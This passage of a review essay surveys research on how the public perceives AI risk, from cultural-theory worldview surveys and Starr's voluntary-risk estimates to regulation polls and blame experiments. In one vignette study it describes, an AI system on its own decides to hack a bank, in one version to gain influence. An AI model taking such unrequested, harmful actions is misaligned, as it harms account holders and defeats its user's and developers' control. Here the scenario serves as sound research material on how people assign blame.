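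If this is the reason, egalitarians should be least enthusiastic about AI that strengthens the police or the army. Yet egalitarians in the public sample were more likely than others to support autonomous weapons, which do little to check hierarchy. The researchers thought the survey's description might have swayed them by saying that such weapons could put fewer service members in danger. More egalitarian students were less supportive of these weapons, perhaps because the students knew more than the public about the campaigns against them.

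Another possible explanation is that some people agree with any statement they are given. After two pilot surveys, the researchers had dropped the statements with reversed wording because scales that included them were unreliable. A person who agreed with every remaining statement would therefore score as egalitarian, individualist and averse to risk, and might well also express support for AI. All three traits tended to predict such support. However, agreement with the techno-sceptical statements predicted less support for the use of AI, and the results changed little when the researchers excluded the least attentive respondents.

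Livingston's study is a useful check because its method is less prone to this problem. He assigned people to whichever way of life they rated highest and excluded anyone with a tie for first, so someone who gave every paragraph an 8 would not count as an egalitarian. He surveyed 834 Americans from the same online platform that O'Shaughnessy and colleagues had used for their sample of the public. He expected egalitarians and fatalists to be more averse to AI than hierarchists and individualists.

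Egalitarians were the least averse to AI. After adjustment for demographic traits and for knowledge and experience of AI, fatalists scored 0.168 higher than egalitarians on an index of aversion to AI, individualists 0.134 higher and hierarchists 0.131 higher. These differences are small, between a fifth and a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread of scores). The difference for hierarchists also falls just short of the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

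Egalitarians scored differently from the other three ways of life, which differed little from one another. Livingston read the results as evidence that people high on grid are more averse, with a smaller effect for group. That reading is more complicated and fits the results less well, because individualists, who are low on grid, scored almost exactly the same as hierarchists, who are high on it.

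He also reported that the differences shrank when he controlled for how risky people thought the areas where AI might be used were, and vanished when he controlled for how much subjective judgement they thought those areas required. These findings may not explain the egalitarian result, because each respondent answered only one of the two sets of questions, so each analysis had half the sample. With the subjectivity questions included, fatalists still scored 0.121 higher than egalitarians, and individualists 0.096 higher. Those gaps are somewhat smaller than before, and the halved sample made the estimates too imprecise to be statistically significant.

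British evidence points the other way. *Artificial intelligence* (Sippy, Margetts and colleagues, 2025), a chapter of the British Social Attitudes report, compares the views of the most left-wing and most right-wing thirds of respondents on eight uses of AI. Each use was scored from −3 to +3 by subtracting respondents' concern about it from the benefit they saw in it. For using AI to decide who qualifies for welfare, the left averaged −0.6 and the right +0.2. For facial recognition by the police, the averages were +0.8 on the left and +1.5 on the right. Both groups averaged −0.7 for driverless cars.

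People on the left were also more worried about discrimination in all seven uses of AI for which the survey offered that concern. For welfare decisions, 23% of people on the left were worried about it, compared with 8% of those on the right. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people who care about equality think AI reduces inequality. It does not directly refute that idea, because left-wing and egalitarian views overlap but are not the same, and Britain in the mid-2020s may differ from the United States in 2021.

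The type of AI may matter more than country or date. In the British survey, 57% of Black respondents were concerned about facial recognition in policing, compared with 39% of the public. But Black and Asian respondents saw more net benefit than others in chatbots for mental health and in large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. An egalitarian could welcome a chatbot that gives tenants free legal advice and object to a camera that helps police pick people out of a crowd. Surveys about "AI in general" leave respondents to decide which kind of system to consider. To test the explanation properly, researchers would have to ask whether people expect a particular system to treat them more equally than the officials it replaces. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' five questions did not cover this.

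### Surveys since the release of ChatGPT

Researchers have surveyed opinion on AI many times since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, but few have used cultural theory's scales. Several recent studies use part of the theory or measure something close to it.

Sippy and colleagues used a left–right scale and a libertarian–authoritarian scale. People with authoritarian views, who resemble hierarchists in valuing order, liked facial recognition in policing much more than libertarians did (1.6 against 0.7). They were also more negative than libertarians about driverless cars (−0.9 against −0.4). Together with demographic traits, the two scales explained between 1% of the variance in scores for mental health chatbots and 16% for facial recognition. The old criticism about low explained variance therefore applies to political scales too.

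Opinions on regulation differed less. Laws that ban some uses of AI and guide the rest would make 76% of people on the left and 70% of those on the right more comfortable with it. Income and digital skills seemed to matter more than politics. The survey also casts some doubt on the prediction that official approval reassures hierarchists most. Assurance from a government regulator would make 54% of people with authoritarian views more comfortable, compared with 58% of libertarians, and the difference disappeared after adjustment for other traits. However, some people with authoritarian views may already have been comfortable, and the question was about comfort rather than blame.

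*Who Is Skeptical About Scientific Innovation?* (2023) compared how well several kinds of belief predicted attitudes to AI, nanotechnology and human gene editing in two Dutch samples totalling 614 people. Spirituality was a key predictor of scepticism about all three. Bastiaan Rutjens, a social psychologist and one of the researchers, said in a University of Amsterdam statement (2023) that political ideology and religiosity are usually not the main sources of scepticism about topics such as AI. If that holds elsewhere, surveys that measure only individualism and egalitarianism may miss the beliefs that best predict scepticism about AI.

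*Trust, experience, and innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) linked concern about AI in the United States to experience with chatbots, trust in science, and whether people put precaution before unrestricted innovation. That last preference resembles a worldview, but it is about technology rather than how society should be organised. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) took individualism and egalitarianism from O'Shaughnessy and colleagues to study public discussion of ChatGPT, but treated them as characteristics of countries. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) cites Douglas and Wildavsky as a reason to expect worries about different hazards to go together. It sorted Americans into groups by their answers to a Pew survey, then predicted group membership from demographic and ideological traits.

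In *Conditional Values*, the largest recent study, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) used World Values Survey answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries and territories. The survey asked whether AI was good or bad for humanity. The researchers sorted people into eleven groups by values and social position, without using their opinions about AI. The share with a favourable view of AI ranged only from 49.1% to 62.2% across the groups, so most of the disagreement was within them. General optimism about science and technology was the strongest predictor of opinions about AI, which is roughly what one would expect if techno-scepticism shapes those opinions.

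Flanders and Nungsari also found that the same value can be linked to different views of AI in different groups. In one group of moderate, secular people, those who relied more on secular reasoning viewed AI more favourably. In another, whose members trusted institutions and joined civic organisations, those who relied more on secular reasoning seemed to view AI less favourably, though the evidence was weaker. The same may be true of egalitarianism, which would help explain why the American and British results differ, but would also strengthen the objection that cultural theory can account for opposite choices.

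### Attitudes and attributions

The main limitation of these surveys is that they measure worldviews and attitudes, not who people think made the decision. Two residents might both oppose driverless taxis and want stricter rules, one because she thinks the company risked other people's safety, and the other because he thinks the council should never have licensed the taxis. Their survey answers could be identical even though they would attribute a collision to different parties.

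Decades ago, cultural theorists made a similar complaint about psychological research on risk. According to Marris and colleagues, these theorists thought that ratings of hazards missed more interesting questions, such as whom people trust to manage a risk and who gets blamed when something goes wrong. Surveys on AI have mostly left out these questions too. Even the short descriptions that O'Shaughnessy and colleagues gave respondents differ in whether anyone appears to have made a decision. The one on predictive policing says that some police departments use AI to decide where to send officers. The one on self-driving cars says that the systems might malfunction or be hacked, but mentions no company that chose to put them on the road.

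One question in the British survey comes closer to measuring blame. It lists possible concerns about facial recognition in policing, including that it would be hard to determine who was responsible for a mistake. Choosing this concern does not show whether a respondent would have blamed the police force, the developer or the arresting officer. The comparisons between left and right, and between libertarians and authoritarians, cover speed, inaccuracy, discrimination and job losses, but not this concern.

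## Surveys on imposed risk, trust and acceptance of AI

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to determine from accident statistics whether people accept a hazard more readily when they have chosen it, and psychologists later asked people directly. Starr and the psychologists used "risk" in its everyday sense, which includes the imposed harms that Luhmann called dangers. Researchers who survey people about AI have borrowed the psychologists' methods, but they mostly ask how risky AI seems, whom people trust and how strictly governments should control it.

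### Starr's estimate

Starr wanted a rule to help governments decide how deadly a technology may be. He assumed a society gradually settles on the risks it is willing to accept, so its accident records reveal its preferences. For each activity, he estimated the rate of deaths and the benefit in dollars. He compared voluntary activities, such as hunting and skiing, with involuntary ones, such as living with electric power. He concluded that the public accepts voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones. He also concluded that the acceptable risk rises with about the third power of the benefit, so an activity that brings twice the benefit can be about eight times as deadly.

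If the first rule held for driverless taxis and passengers accepted one death per ten million hours of riding, pedestrians would accept only one per ten billion hours of walking near the taxis.

Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reworked Starr's data and found that his curve for involuntary risks rested on four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so their place on the chart was arbitrary. Without them, the best-fitting involuntary curve rises with about the sixth power of the benefit, while the voluntary curve rises with the power 1.8. Doubling the benefit would multiply the acceptable risk by about 64 for involuntary activities and about 3.5 for voluntary ones. The two curves cross, so the ratio between them depends on the size of the benefit and cannot always be 1,000. Otway and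 Cohen thought that personal control and the chance to avoid exposure probably matter, but they considered any numerical ratio speculative.

The benefits were uncertain too. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a year for each American by estimating how much the economy would lose without it. Otway and Cohen showed that using the utility companies' output instead gives only about $100.

It is also odd to class cars and airliners as involuntary. A commuter with no bus service has little choice about driving, but a family flying to the seaside could have stayed at home. The same activity can be voluntary for one person and involuntary for another, as with the taxi's passenger and the pedestrian, but Starr's chart had to put each activity in one group or the other.

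A more basic objection is that accident records show what people put up with, which may be more than they approve of. Starr noted that Americans travelled more by car as driving became safer. Otway and Cohen pointed out that disposable income grew about fourfold while car travel grew about sevenfold, so people may have travelled more by car because they had become able to afford cars. The records also don't show what people knew about the risks at the time.

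### Asking people directly

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues tested Starr's assumption that society has already settled on acceptable levels of risk. They asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, and how much risk would be acceptable. Most thought that current risks were too high, which is hard to reconcile with Starr's assumption. The risks they perceived had little relation to the benefits they perceived, but the levels of risk they considered acceptable were higher for activities with greater benefits. Starr was therefore partly right, in that people will tolerate more risk for more benefit, even if they do not think that existing risks reflect this.

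The participants also rated nine qualities of each risk, such as whether people face it voluntarily, whether they can control it and whether they dread it. The nine ratings overlapped so much that two underlying dimensions accounted for most of the differences. Later psychometric studies usually call these dimensions dread and the unknown. Dread covers hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic or unfair in who bears the harm and who benefits. The unknown covers hazards that are new, poorly understood or slow to show their effects.

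Slovic concluded in 1987 that Starr had overstated the role of voluntariness, because familiarity, control, fairness and the potential for catastrophe also affect which risks people accept. These qualities tend to vary together. A skier chooses the slope, controls her speed and endangers few other people, whereas someone who lives near a nuclear plant may have had no choice about the risk, can't control it and fears an accident that could ruin a whole region. If people tolerate skiing more readily, any of these differences could be the reason.

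Driverless taxis separate choice from control. The passenger chose the ride but has no control over the car. The pedestrian did not choose to share the street with it, but she has some control because she can look both ways and wait on the kerb. The passenger should be more accepting if choice matters most, and the pedestrian might be if control matters most.

Researchers still use the approach. *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, a replication of the 1978 study, updated the list to 24 activities, including some of more recent concern. Every participant rated both risks and benefits, so researchers can check whether a person who sees more benefit in a technology also sees less risk in it, as they have found for many technologies.

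### How people weigh the risks and benefits of AI

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) applied the psychometric approach to AI in a survey of 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, 77 of them in Germany. Each person assessed 15 scenarios drawn at random from a list of 71, such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat". They rated how likely each scenario was, how risky it would be for themselves and for society, how useful it would be, and whether it would be positive or negative overall. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

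The public gave AI an average of 35 for risk, −5 for benefit and −20 for overall value. The experts gave it 19, 15 and −4. To see how people combined risk and benefit into an overall judgement, Brauner and colleagues fitted a regression to each group's answers. With all ratings on the same scale, the results were:

- public: value = −3.6 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit
- experts: value = −10.1 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit

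If a member of the public rates AI 50 points riskier but no less useful, the first equation lowers her overall judgement by 18 points. For an expert, the drop is 10 points. The difference between the two risk weights is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the experts' equation has a lower baseline. When risk and benefit are both rated 50, the overall value is about 14 for the public and 11 for the experts. At the public's average ratings, both equations give about −20. The experts' higher average opinion of AI therefore comes from seeing less risk and more benefit, not from giving risk less weight.

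The gap between the experts and the public could fit Luhmann's argument about decision makers and the people affected by their decisions, but the experts' knowledge of AI, their age or their choice of career could explain it equally well. Brauner and colleagues describe the experts as people who shape AI and the public as people who use it or feel its effects. But a university researcher who studies image recognition doesn't decide whether driverless taxis come to a city. The experts were also much younger than the public sample, with a median age of 36.5 against 51, and 93 of the 119 experts were men.

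The researchers dropped the question about risk to society from the analysis because the answers were so similar to those about personal risk. People may hardly distinguish between the two when they think about AI, or they may have hurried through two similar questions about each scenario.

A smaller study, *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), gave the same scenarios to 52 people from Germany and 60 from China.

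| Respondents | Number | Weight of risk | Weight of benefit | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German public | 1,100 | −0.361 | +0.703 | 82% |
| Academic AI experts | 119 | −0.195 | +0.623 | 55% |
| Germans in the smaller study | 52 | −0.337 | +0.715 | 84% |
| Chinese in the smaller study | 60 | −0.463 | +0.484 | 63% |

The Chinese respondents gave risk and benefit nearly equal weight, while the Germans gave benefit about twice as much weight as risk. Yet the Chinese respondents saw AI as less risky (4 versus 18) and rated it much more positively overall (20 versus −12). So people can give risk substantial weight and still like AI if they think the risk is small.

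The German weights are close to those in the larger study, which makes them more credible, but the Chinese figures have no such support. The researchers recruited through their own social networks, and a Chinese graduate student sent the survey to friends, colleagues and family. The median ages were 25 and 28, and most respondents had a degree. Because each person saw only 15 of the 71 scenarios, about a dozen people in each country rated each one. This helps explain some extreme results, such as a German average of −100 for AI knowing personal secrets.

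In all four groups, perceived benefit predicted the overall judgement better than perceived risk did. That is less informative than it seems, because rating something "useful" is similar to rating it "positive". The scenarios, like the surveys on worldviews, leave out who made the decision.

### Trust and support for slowing or banning AI

The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey asked Americans about policy as well as attitudes. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 1,099 adults to a supplement that ran from May to July 2023. Three statements measured support for slowing AI, including "I support government regulation that slows down AI development". Three others measured support for bans on AI smarter than humans, on data centres large enough to train it, and on sentience in robots and AI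 systems. On scales from 1 to 7, average support was 4.8 for slowing AI and 4.7 for the bans.

Four statements measured perceived risk. Respondents agreed least that AI is likely to cause human extinction (3.9), more that it may harm them personally (4.4) or harm people in the United States (4.9), and most that it may harm future generations (5.1). The measure of trust in companies included whether the creators of large language models "put safety over profits".

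The table compares simple correlations with results from a regression that controls for the other measures and for traits such as age, income and political orientation. Each regression figure is the change in support, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in the measure.

| Measure | Slowing AI: correlation | Slowing AI: regression | Bans: correlation | Bans: regression |
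|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.41 | −0.14 | −0.26 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.46 | −0.18 | −0.38 | −0.16 |
| Trust in government, three questions | −0.05 | 0.16 | −0.01 | 0.12 |
| Trust in government, one question (separate regression) | −0.28 | 0.08 | −0.20 | 0.08 |

Perceived risk was the strongest predictor of support for slowing AI and for bans. Including it in the regressions raised the share of variance explained from 28% to 46% for slowing AI and from 20% to 46% for bans. Trust in companies no longer predicted opposition to bans once perceived risk was included. Bullock and colleagues suggest that such trust may matter mainly because it makes AI seem less risky.

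They also conclude that people who trust the government favour regulation, but this holds only in the regression, which compares people with similar trust in AI companies. Without that adjustment, people who trusted the government more were less likely to support either policy. The sign changes because people who trust the government usually trust AI companies too. Suppose Ann trusts both her town council and the local taxi firm, Ben trusts neither, and Carla trusts only the council. Ann sees no need for new taxi rules, Ben wants some, and Carla wants them most because she expects the council to enforce them well. Comparing Ann with Ben suggests that trust in the council goes with less support for rules. Comparing Carla with Ben, who distrusts the taxi firm as much as she does, suggests the opposite, and this is the kind of comparison the regression makes.

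The three-question version produces a larger effect, but two of its questions are about whether governments have the power to regulate AI. Someone who thinks governments lack that power may see a law to slow AI as pointless, however honest the politicians are.

None of this shows that perceived risk causes people to support a ban. Someone who already wants AI banned, perhaps because it threatens her job, may agree more readily that it is harmful. A frightening news report could also produce both opinions. Bullock and colleagues say that experiments are needed to separate these possibilities. The questions on risk also leave out decisions. For example, "Robots/AIs may be harmful to me personally" doesn't mention a company.

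### Worry that nobody will answer for AI

The Eurobarometer, a regular poll for the EU institutions, came closer to asking about responsibility. In November 2019 it asked people which possible consequences of AI concerned them. Wilczek, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Eder (2024), in *Government regulation or industry self-regulation of AI*, analysed 7,855 answers from ten countries. Half of the respondents chose situations "where it is unclear who is responsible", which the survey illustrated with accidents caused by self-driving cars. Discrimination was chosen by 44%, and situations "where there is nobody to complain to in case of problems" by 39%.

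The poll also asked how to ensure that companies develop AI ethically. Most respondents (58%) answered that "public policy intervention is needed", while 18% thought the industry could deal with the issues itself. The other 24% chose neither.

People who worried about having nobody to complain to were more likely to want public policy and less likely to want self-regulation. Their odds of choosing public policy were 1.38 times those of other people, after adjusting for country and personal traits. For example, if 55% of the others chose it, about 63% of the worried group would. Concern about discrimination was more strongly linked to choosing public policy, with odds 2.09 times as high.

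By contrast, people who worried that responsibility would be unclear were more likely to choose public policy and also more likely to choose self-regulation. Wilczek and colleagues infer that people see both government and industry as possible solutions to unclear responsibility, but only government as a solution when there is nobody to complain to. This is plausible, since a taxi firm could name the person in charge of each car, but a pedestrian with a complaint against the firm may want someone outside it to hear her. Another possible explanation is that each respondent could choose only one answer, so both percentages can rise if people with this worry are less likely to be among the 24% who chose neither.

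The study mainly tested whether national culture affects these opinions. It used a score for uncertainty avoidance, the extent to which people in a culture feel threatened by ambiguous or unknown situations. Denmark scored lowest of the ten countries, at 23, and Poland highest, at 93. People in countries with higher scores were more likely to worry about unclear responsibility and about having nobody to complain to. Because both worries are associated with wanting public policy, Wilczek and colleagues describe an indirect link from culture to support for government rules. But before adjustment, people in countries with higher scores were *less* likely to want government rules, and after adjustment there was no overall link. The direct link was with support for self-regulation, which was higher in countries with higher scores.

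The cultural results are also fragile. The analysis controlled for five types of media system, and each type contained two of the ten countries. The effect of culture therefore depends on comparisons within pairs, such as Poland with the Czech Republic and France with Italy. One pair, Britain and Ireland, had identical scores, so it added nothing. Any other difference between Poles and Czechs in 2019 could have affected the result.

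### Why nearly everyone supports some regulation

Support for regulation depends heavily on how strict the proposal is. In June 2023 the German polling company Forsa asked 1,506 people by telephone whether there should be legal requirements for AI, and about 90% said yes. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) used these data to study which opinions go together.

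They fitted a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of variables connected by arrows. Each variable has a table of probabilities that depend only on the variables whose arrows point to it. In this network, support for legal requirements depends partly on what people think of the EU's planned AI rules:

| Opinion of the EU rules | Share of respondents | Support for legal requirements |
|---|---|---|
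| Not strict enough | 31.8% | 93.4% |
| Appropriate | 48.9% | 92.2% |
| Too strict | 11.4% | 72.9% |
| Don't know | 7.9% | 87.6% |

Weighting each group's support by its share gives the overall figure of 90%. Even among people who thought the EU rules too strict, nearly three-quarters wanted some legal requirements.

In the network, a strong fear can also have little effect on an opinion. Of the people who strongly agreed that AI could become uncontrollable, 48% thought the EU rules were not strict enough, compared with 17% of those who strongly disagreed. But if those shares replace the ones in the table, support for legal requirements is about 91% in the first group and 88% in the second. Most people who do not fear losing control of AI still want it to obey some laws. Perceived risk mattered much more in the AIMS survey, probably because a ban on advanced AI is far more drastic than "legal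 requirements". The 90% support for legal requirements does not show how many people would support a particular law.

Party preference made a modest difference. Support was 94% among people who intended to vote for left-wing parties and 88% among those who intended to vote for right-wing ones. It was lowest, at 84%, in a mixed group that included non-voters. People who had recently seen or heard about AI in the media were more supportive (92% against 82%), although this might be because people who follow the news differ in other ways from those who don't.

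As with O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' model, the data can't establish which way the arrows should point. Cremaschi and colleagues ruled out some directions beforehand, such as an effect of opinions about regulation on a person's interest in AI. This simplification is reasonable, but someone might become interested in AI because she is angry about how little the law restricts it.

### Acceptance and having a say

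*Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025) found that acceptance of AI was lower in more democratic countries. If people resent technology that others impose on them, we might expect the opposite, because citizens of more democratic countries have more influence over their government. The paper compared each country's score for democracy, on a scale from 0 to 10, with its average answer to a survey question about how far people "accept / approve" the use of AI. The survey covered 48,340 adults in 47 countries and ran from November 2024 to January 2025. After adjustment for income, education, knowledge of AI and other traits, a country that scored five points higher for democracy had an average about 0.2 points lower on the seven-point acceptance scale. Using democracy scores from 2017, before the boom in AI, gave similar results.

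Kiss and Rosa-García suggest, as one explanation, that people who are used to opaque decisions by officials may object less to opaque decisions by computers. If so, high acceptance is sometimes a sign of resignation. Survey respondents in authoritarian countries may also be more cautious about criticising a technology that their government promotes. The researchers stress that they found correlations between countries, not effects. With only 47 countries, they could not control for many other differences, and a pattern among national averages need not hold for individuals. For example, people who feel they have a say might be the most accepting within a single country. The democracy score also doesn't measure influence over AI, since voters in a highly democratic country may have had no chance to vote on a taxi firm's licence.

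Testing the claim about imposed risk requires comparing people who face the same AI system in different positions, but many surveys consider only potential users. For example, *Understanding Risk Preference and Risk Perception When Adopting High-Risk and Low-Risk AI* (Wei, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) asked 406 people about adopting autonomous vehicles and recommendation algorithms, and found a general tendency towards caution. Adopting a technology is a choice, so the results provide little evidence about people who would encounter autonomous vehicles on the street without having chosen to use them.

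In 2018 Lynn Hulse and her colleagues reported a survey of almost 1,000 people, who thought driverless cars riskier than ordinary cars for a passenger but less risky for a pedestrian. This seems to contradict Starr, because the pedestrian is the one who has no choice. Control could explain the result, since someone who gives up driving to ride in a driverless car loses control over the vehicle, while a pedestrian never had any. However, the survey measured how risky the cars seemed, and a pedestrian could think them safer than human drivers and still object to not being asked.

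For pedestrians, ordinary traffic is an imposed risk too. Driverless taxis replace a hazard created by thousands of drivers with one created by a single company. If residents object to the taxis but tolerate human drivers who injure more people, lack of choice alone cannot explain the difference. Residents may dislike the taxis' novelty or the company's profit from them, or they may find it easier to attribute injuries to a decision when a single company made it.

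An experiment could help separate these explanations. Researchers could give all participants the same injury figures for the same taxis. They could then tell a random half that residents had approved the service in a referendum, and the other half that the company had started it without asking. If the first half accepted the taxis more readily, the difference would have to come from what they were told about who decided. The researchers could also test the effect of control by randomly varying whether residents can ban the taxis from their own street.

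## Experiments on how people divide blame between users, developers and AI

Psychologists use vignette experiments to study who people think made the decision that led to a harm, which opinion surveys on AI seldom ask. Each participant reads one of several versions of a short invented story, assigned at random, and rates how much blame each party deserves, often on a scale from 0 to 100. For example, half the participants might read that a driverless taxi hit a pedestrian because its software failed to detect her, and the other half that it hit her because a remote supervisor had told it to drive on.

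### Two models of blame

Most of these experiments draw on one of two theories of how people arrive at a judgement of blame. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, proposed a "path model", in which people work through a series of questions:

1. Did an event break a norm?
2. Did a person or group cause it? If not, people may be angry or sad, but they have nobody to blame.
3. Did that person or group act intentionally?
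4. If so, did their reasons justify the act?
5. If not, should they have prevented the event, and could they have done so?

The taxi firm did not intend to hit the pedestrian, so blame for the firm depends on the fifth question. If tests at night would have revealed the fault, and a careful firm would have run them, people should blame the firm heavily. They should hardly blame a passenger who could not stop the car. Malle and colleagues also point out that people expect grounds for blame. It sounds odd to say that a man deserves blame but that one can't say why, whereas someone can call an act wrong without explaining it.

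The model leaves open whether people treat software as something that can act. If they see the taxi's program as a mechanism, like a brake cable, they should look for a human cause instead, but if they see it as an agent, they may blame the program itself.

Alicke (2000), in *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame*, argued that people judge how much control someone had over a harm. He distinguished three kinds of control: whether the person chose the behaviour freely, how far the behaviour caused the harm, and whether the person wanted and foresaw the result. Much of this overlaps with the path model. But Alicke also argued that people react almost at once to the event and those involved, and then tend to interpret the evidence in ways that support blaming the person they dislike. In a 1992 experiment, he described a driver who crashed while speeding home to hide something from his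 parents. Participants were more likely to name the driver as the main cause of the same crash when he was hiding cocaine than when he was hiding an anniversary present. By this account, a resident who detests the taxi firm will more readily believe that it could have prevented the collision.

In an earlier chapter, *Moral, Cognitive, and Social* (2012), Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe called theories of these two types "blame-late" and "blame-early". Spellman, in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, responded to the path model by proposing that judgements of cause and blame may repeatedly influence each other. Experiments on AI rarely settle which theory is right, because they usually collect ratings of cause, foresight and blame from the same person within a few minutes, and all three theories predict that those ratings will rise and fall together.

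### A user, an AI and a robbed bank

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies with British and American participants. The first had 50 participants, and the others had about 160 each. In the basic story, a man called Henry Brown asks a popular AI system to "generate money quickly", without mentioning crime. The AI considers its options, hacks hundreds of accounts at a bank and causes millions of dollars in losses. The table gives the average blame in each version of the story.

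| Study | What happens | Brown | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brown asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 45 | 78 | – |
| 2 | Brown orders the hack, AI obeys | 87 | 47 | – |
| 2 | Brown asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 50 | 74 | – |
| 2 | AI chooses both the goal and the hack | 49 | 73 | – |
| 3 | AI orders the hack, Brown obeys | 87 | 57 | – |
| 3 | AI asks for money, Brown chooses to hack | 94 | 26 | – |
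| 4 | Brown orders the hack, developer had ignored test results | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| 4 | AI chooses to hack, developer had skipped tests | 36 | 68 | 82 |
| 5 | Brown orders the hack, story splits the AI into two parts | 93 | 48 and 50 | – |
| 5 | AI chooses to hack, story splits the AI into two parts | 28 | 70 and 79 | – |

Participants disagreed widely, which the averages don't show. In the first study, the standard deviation of blame for Brown was 35 points, so many participants must have rated him far above or far below the average of 45.

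When Brown ordered the hack, people blamed him much more and the AI much less. The AI carried out the theft in both stories, so participants must have cared about who chose the crime. It is less certain how much of the shift came from the order, because that story also calls Brown "a malicious user" and, if Alicke is right, the label alone could make people blame him more.

In the most autonomous version, Brown only tells the AI about his political projects and his wish to pay for a campaign. The AI decides for itself that money would increase its influence. Blame for Brown was 49, almost the same as when he had asked for money. That is a lot of blame for only describing his plans. Perhaps participants thought he should have been more careful, or perhaps those who were unsure chose a number near the middle.

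The role swap shows that, in every role, people blamed a human more than an AI that did the same thing. A human who hacked the bank on his own initiative received a blame score of 94, compared with 74 for an AI. For obeying an order to hack, the human received 87 and the AI 47. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free to refuse. The AI in the first study therefore received more blame than Brown because of what it did, not because it was an AI, and a human in its place would probably have received even more.

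#### Adding a developer

The fourth study added the AI's developer to the scenario. In one version, the developer's tests had shown that the AI could identify banks and suggest ways to attack them, but the developer released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, the developer had not tested the AI properly. Brown also left the AI unsupervised while he went shopping, although the developer expected users to watch it.

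People blamed Brown less than in the second study, 36 instead of 50, even though his absence should have counted against him. Blame for the AI fell only from 74 to 68, which could be due to chance. Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a human to the story changes how people judge the other humans but not how they judge the AI.

The data support this only weakly. The fall for Brown was statistically significant and the fall for the AI was not, but the two falls did not differ significantly in a direct test. The comparison also uses separate groups recruited for different studies, and the second study's story includes Brown's campaign plans, which the fourth leaves out. In the first study, whose story also leaves them out, Brown received 45, and a fall from 45 to 36 could easily be chance with samples of this size.

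When Brown ordered the hack, adding the developer did not reduce participants' blame for Brown at all. But they rated the losses as more likely to have happened without him, with the average rising from 24 to 59 out of 100. They may have thought that once such a system was on the market, somebody else would have used it to rob a bank.

#### Splitting the AI into parts

The fifth study added no new person, but its story described the AI as a language model, which interpreted the request and planned the steps, and an "agentic tool", which carried them out. When the AI chose the crime, people blamed the tool somewhat more than the language model (79 versus 70). They blamed the two almost equally when Brown ordered it.

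Blame for Brown fell to 28 when the AI chose the crime, lower than when the story included the developer. This time the direct test did show that the change in blame for Brown differed from the change for the AI. So something other than the developer being human may have reduced blame for Brown in the fourth study. People may blame a user less whenever a story has more parties to rate, or more detail about what happened between the request and the harm.

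Splitting the AI into two parts lowered its rating as a cause from 80 to an average of about 74. The paper reports a fall to 69, roughly twice as large, but 69 is the rating of the language model alone.

### Earlier experiments on cars

Experiments on driving have produced seemingly contradictory results. The best known appeared as a preprint by Awad, Levine and colleagues, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), and then, with two more studies, as *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020). Participants read about a car with a main driver and a standby driver who should step in if the main driver makes a mistake. Either could be a human or a machine. In some stories, the main driver heads for a pedestrian and the standby driver does nothing, so both make a mistake and the pedestrian dies. The table shows average ratings from the first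 study, which had 786 American participants. Each rating combines how much participants blamed a driver with how far they thought that driver caused the death.

| Main driver | Standby driver | Rating of main driver | Rating of standby driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 74 | 74 |
| Human | Machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Human | 57 | 73 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 |

People blamed a machine 11 to 15 points less when it shared the driving with a human than when it shared the driving with another machine. Most of this blame did not shift to the human, who received about as much as when both drivers were human. The reduction appeared only when both drivers made mistakes. When the main driver was on a safe course and the standby driver wrongly swerved into a pedestrian, people gave the standby driver a blame score of 84 if it was a machine and 87 if it was a human.

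Awad and colleagues could not explain the reduction. Participants rated the human and the machine as equally competent, so low expectations of the machine were not the reason. The researchers feared that juries would be too lenient with carmakers after such crashes, and suggested that national safety rules might need to set standards instead of the courts.

The size of the effect varied widely. In the 2020 version, the human received about 17 points more blame than the machine in each of the first two studies. The gap was 4 points in the third study, where the drivers had to choose between killing one pedestrian and killing five, and 11 points in the fourth. The fifth study was the largest, with 2,000 participants, and its gap of only 3 points is a weak basis for predicting what juries would decide.

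The standby driver also creates a problem for the path model, under which a driver who could not have prevented the crash should receive little blame. Someone who watches a car drive itself for an hour tends to lose track of the road and needs time to take over again. Yet *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (2022) reports that people blame such drivers. People may think the driver had a choice earlier, when he decided to rely on the automation. Or they may blame him first and overestimate his control afterwards, as Alicke would expect.

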